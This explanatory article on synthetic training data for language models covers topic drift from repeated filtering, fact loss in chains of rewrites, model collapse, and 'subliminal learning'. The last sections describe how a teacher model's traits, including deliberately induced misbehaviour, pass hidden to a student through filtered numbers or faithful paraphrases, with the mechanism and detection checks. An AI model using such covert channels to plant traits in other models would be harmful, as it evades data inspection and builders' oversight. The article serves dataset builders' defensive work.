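Single rounds of this process have already happened outside experiments. Ferbach and colleagues cite JourneyDB, a public dataset of pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney picked from sets of four. For text, FinePhrase comes close to a second round. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 partly on FineWeb-Edu and later had it rewrite pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored highly, so one Llama model's preferences shaped the material twice. The evidence for drift over many rounds comes from experiments, mostly with images.

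A builder can detect this drift by comparing the mix of topics, styles and sources in each selection with the mix in the original pool. Comparing each round only with the previous one makes the change look small. Without fresh text, the formal share rises by five points between the fourth and fifth rounds, but by 38 points in total.

Rerunning the filter on a fixed hand-labelled set tests whether the filter itself has changed. A downloaded model that nobody retrains will keep giving that set the same scores, however far the pool drifts. But if the builder trains a new classifier on each selection, scores on the fixed set will show whether the classifier has become harsher on conversational text.

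### Rewriting what a model has already rewritten

Text can also drift when nobody trains a new model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 model calls, where each call received only the previous version. They used six models, four of them open-weight, and 20 starting texts from scientific abstracts, news and social media. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and task, or 1,800 in total.

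Toxicity, a classifier's estimate of how rude or disrespectful a text is, quickly fell close to zero. The texts' positive or negative tone stayed fairly stable under rephrasing but shifted more in the two freer tasks. The direction of some changes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

One chain began with a furious online comment whose writer called the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was a measured note ending a friendship over a "lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The rephrasing had changed the facts as well as the tone, since the original writer insisted that the two had never been friends.

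To measure such pulls, the team fitted a straight line to the values at the two ends of the chains:

final value = a + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, running chain after chain moves every text towards the same value, a / (1 − s), which the team calls an attractor. For example, if a is 0.2 and s is 0.5, a text that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.3 and 0.35, while one that starts at 1 moves to 0.7, then 0.55 and 0.475, so both approach 0.4. The strength of the pull is 1 − s.

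The team found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but random variation between the ends of a chain also lowers s, which makes this result less striking. The differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased text and strongest when they continued it, so a tightly worded prompt limits drift.

Testing a single rewrite can also favour a model that does worse over repeated rewrites. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one rewrite, but by the ninth, Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's.

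*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how facts change when open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, it said that a small car had received compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion. Translation through French, German and Dutch distorted the facts much less.

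The team also had models rephrase 30 news items 100 times in succession, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts were still losing facts by the end of the chain, as judged by the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chains that mixed Llama, Mistral and Gemma lost facts faster than chains that used one model, so alternating between models does not reliably prevent this loss.

Stricter prompts and a low temperature both helped. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. In translations through French at almost zero temperature, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

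That stability comes with less variety. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini rephrase single sentences 50 times in succession. When the models always chose the most likely word, most chains soon entered a short loop. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen kept switching between "begin" and "start". Llama alternated between a story that commences and a narrative that begins, and never returned to "we". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, but it also allowed facts to change in the translation experiment.

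Chains of fifty or a hundred rewrites come from laboratory experiments, while data pipelines such as REWIRE and FinePhrase make each new text directly from a web page. Short chains can still form by accident, because models produced some of the pages in recent crawls and dataset builders can't reliably tell which.

Keeping the source and comparing every later version with it reveals the damage. If each rewrite preserves 98% of the facts in its input, comparing it with the previous version will always show 98% preserved, even though only about 82% of the original facts survive ten rewrites and 36% survive fifty. A fixed set of passages, with their facts listed by hand, makes this check easy to repeat whenever the pipeline changes. Running the same passages through a rewriter from another model family helps to find the cause. If only one of the two makes angry passages polite, the preference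 probably comes from that model. If both do, it may come from the prompt or from something the two models share.

### Model collapse, and what keeping the originals achieves

Rare kinds of text can disappear even if no filter or rewriter disfavours them. A phrase that occurs in one document in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 documents, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase may never produce it, and then a later model trained only on that model's output can't learn it.

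Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Models trained on generated data first lose the rare material, and later their output may bear little resemblance to the original data. The paper gives three causes: sampling loses some material by chance, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure introduces errors.

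In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and they trained the next generation on these continuations, repeating the process for later generations. Perplexity on real articles was 34 after training on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points in the generations trained on generated text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance declined only slightly.

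Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the alarming results came from throwing the old data away. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next models got worse at predicting real TinyStories text. When the team added the new stories to everything collected before, the models stayed as good or improved. A larger collection made up only of generated stories still led to decline, though a slower one, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the loop better than it tests the loss of human writing.)

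A simplified mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to its predecessor's output, shows why. If the first generation adds one unit of error, the total after n generations grows as follows:

| What happens to the data | Total error | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace the old | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 |
| New data replace the old, in ever larger amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.9 |
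| New data join the old and the originals | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.5 |

The first two sums grow without limit, the second very slowly. The third never exceeds about 1.64.

Keeping the original texts prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't make generated text as good as real text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating generated data still gives a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical model, mixing the two kinds of data can leave an error that no amount of further data removes, though a two-stage training procedure avoids the problem in that model. Whether either result carries over to large language models is an open question.

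The best evidence at a realistic scale covers a single generation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. It found no sign of collapse from rephrased web pages, but did find the predicted pattern with textbooks a model had written from scratch. A mix with one third textbooks eventually beat plain web text, while a mix with two thirds did worse. Rephrasing is probably safer because each output stays tied to a different human page.

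FinePhrase and REWIRE keep originals in the mix, which gives them some protection against collapse. To check for collapse, a builder should count rare topics, words and dialects in both the new text and the originals.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a rewriter's unwanted preference may pass into a later model even if the builder deletes every text that shows it. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) that the student, asked about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, chose owls 48 percentage points more often than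 before.

The effect also occurred with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems, and it applied to harmful traits as well as harmless tastes. A teacher that the team had trained to behave badly in general passed on this behaviour through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

The theoretical explanation depends on the shared starting point. Let the teacher differ from the base model by a small change Δ in its parameters. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. A student that starts from the same base model and takes one small step to reduce this difference changes its own parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

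Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, even when the prompts contain only numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The formula also doesn't predict how much of a particular trait the student will acquire.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in open-weight models, instructing a teacher model to love owls acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. The student model learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data prevented nearly all of the trait's transfer. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why a trait rarely passes between them.

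### How fragile the effect is

The original study also found the effect in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, but only for four animals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) produced the effect for more animals in Qwen and also found it in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters.

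The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one setting, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training. The share was 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree with part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models published in versions that differ in only one respect, such as the random starting values or the order of the training data. They measured how often, and by how much, a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did.

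| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

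A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a student's parameters, so LoRA alone can't explain the effect. Their models were much smaller than Nief and colleagues' Qwen, which may explain the difference.

They also found that the hidden signal is sometimes quite simple. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Comparing word or number frequencies with those from an unbiased copy of the teacher might therefore reveal some cases, though a builder rarely has such a copy.

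### Faithful paraphrases, labels and selection

Gisler and colleagues brought the experiment closer to dataset building. They told the closed model GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model kept only the paraphrases it rated as almost perfectly faithful. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of these chose the teacher's animal more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but less than 3 each for elephants and wolves, and it was not significant for owls.

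The preference passed to the student model even through sentences that insulted the preferred animal. After training on insults to dolphins that had been paraphrased by a model that preferred dolphins, the student chose dolphins 18.1 percentage points more often. No person checked the full set of paraphrases, so some may have slightly changed the meaning, but a third model rejected only about 1 to 2% of those already accepted. Blank and colleagues found that their steering-vector explanation also held for paraphrased text in open-weight models.

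A rewrite can therefore pass every faithfulness test described so far and still carry a trait from the model that wrote it. Labels may also carry traits. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that reads images and text had a strong preference for one animal and assigned numerical labels in an unrelated task. A student that started from the same model and trained on those labels acquired part of the preference, and training on more labels could transfer more of it.

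The teacher doesn't have to produce the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method where researchers give a model a trait, have it score existing examples and keep those that agree with it best. Tang and colleagues cite this method as one of two demonstrations that preferences can pass between model families through filtered ordinary language. The shared-base explanation may not apply to these cases, because ordinary language has more room than numbers for faint hints of the trait, and any model could pick up those hints.

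All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments that deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences, and most of them used the same model as teacher and student. Pretraining a new model on another model's rewrites is less risky than fine-tuning a model on text the same model wrote or selected, which is a common way to improve models cheaply.

A builder can detect this kind of transfer, even though reading the data won't reveal it, by using a second rewriter. The builder has a model from another family rewrite the same sources, trains a second student from the same starting point, and compares the two students' behaviour. A trait that appears only in the first student probably came from the first rewriter. The comparison works only for traits that someone thinks to test. Questioning the rewriter directly takes less work but is less reliable, because Tang and colleagues found that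 one way of training a teacher strengthened the teacher's own preference while reducing how much of it passed to the student.
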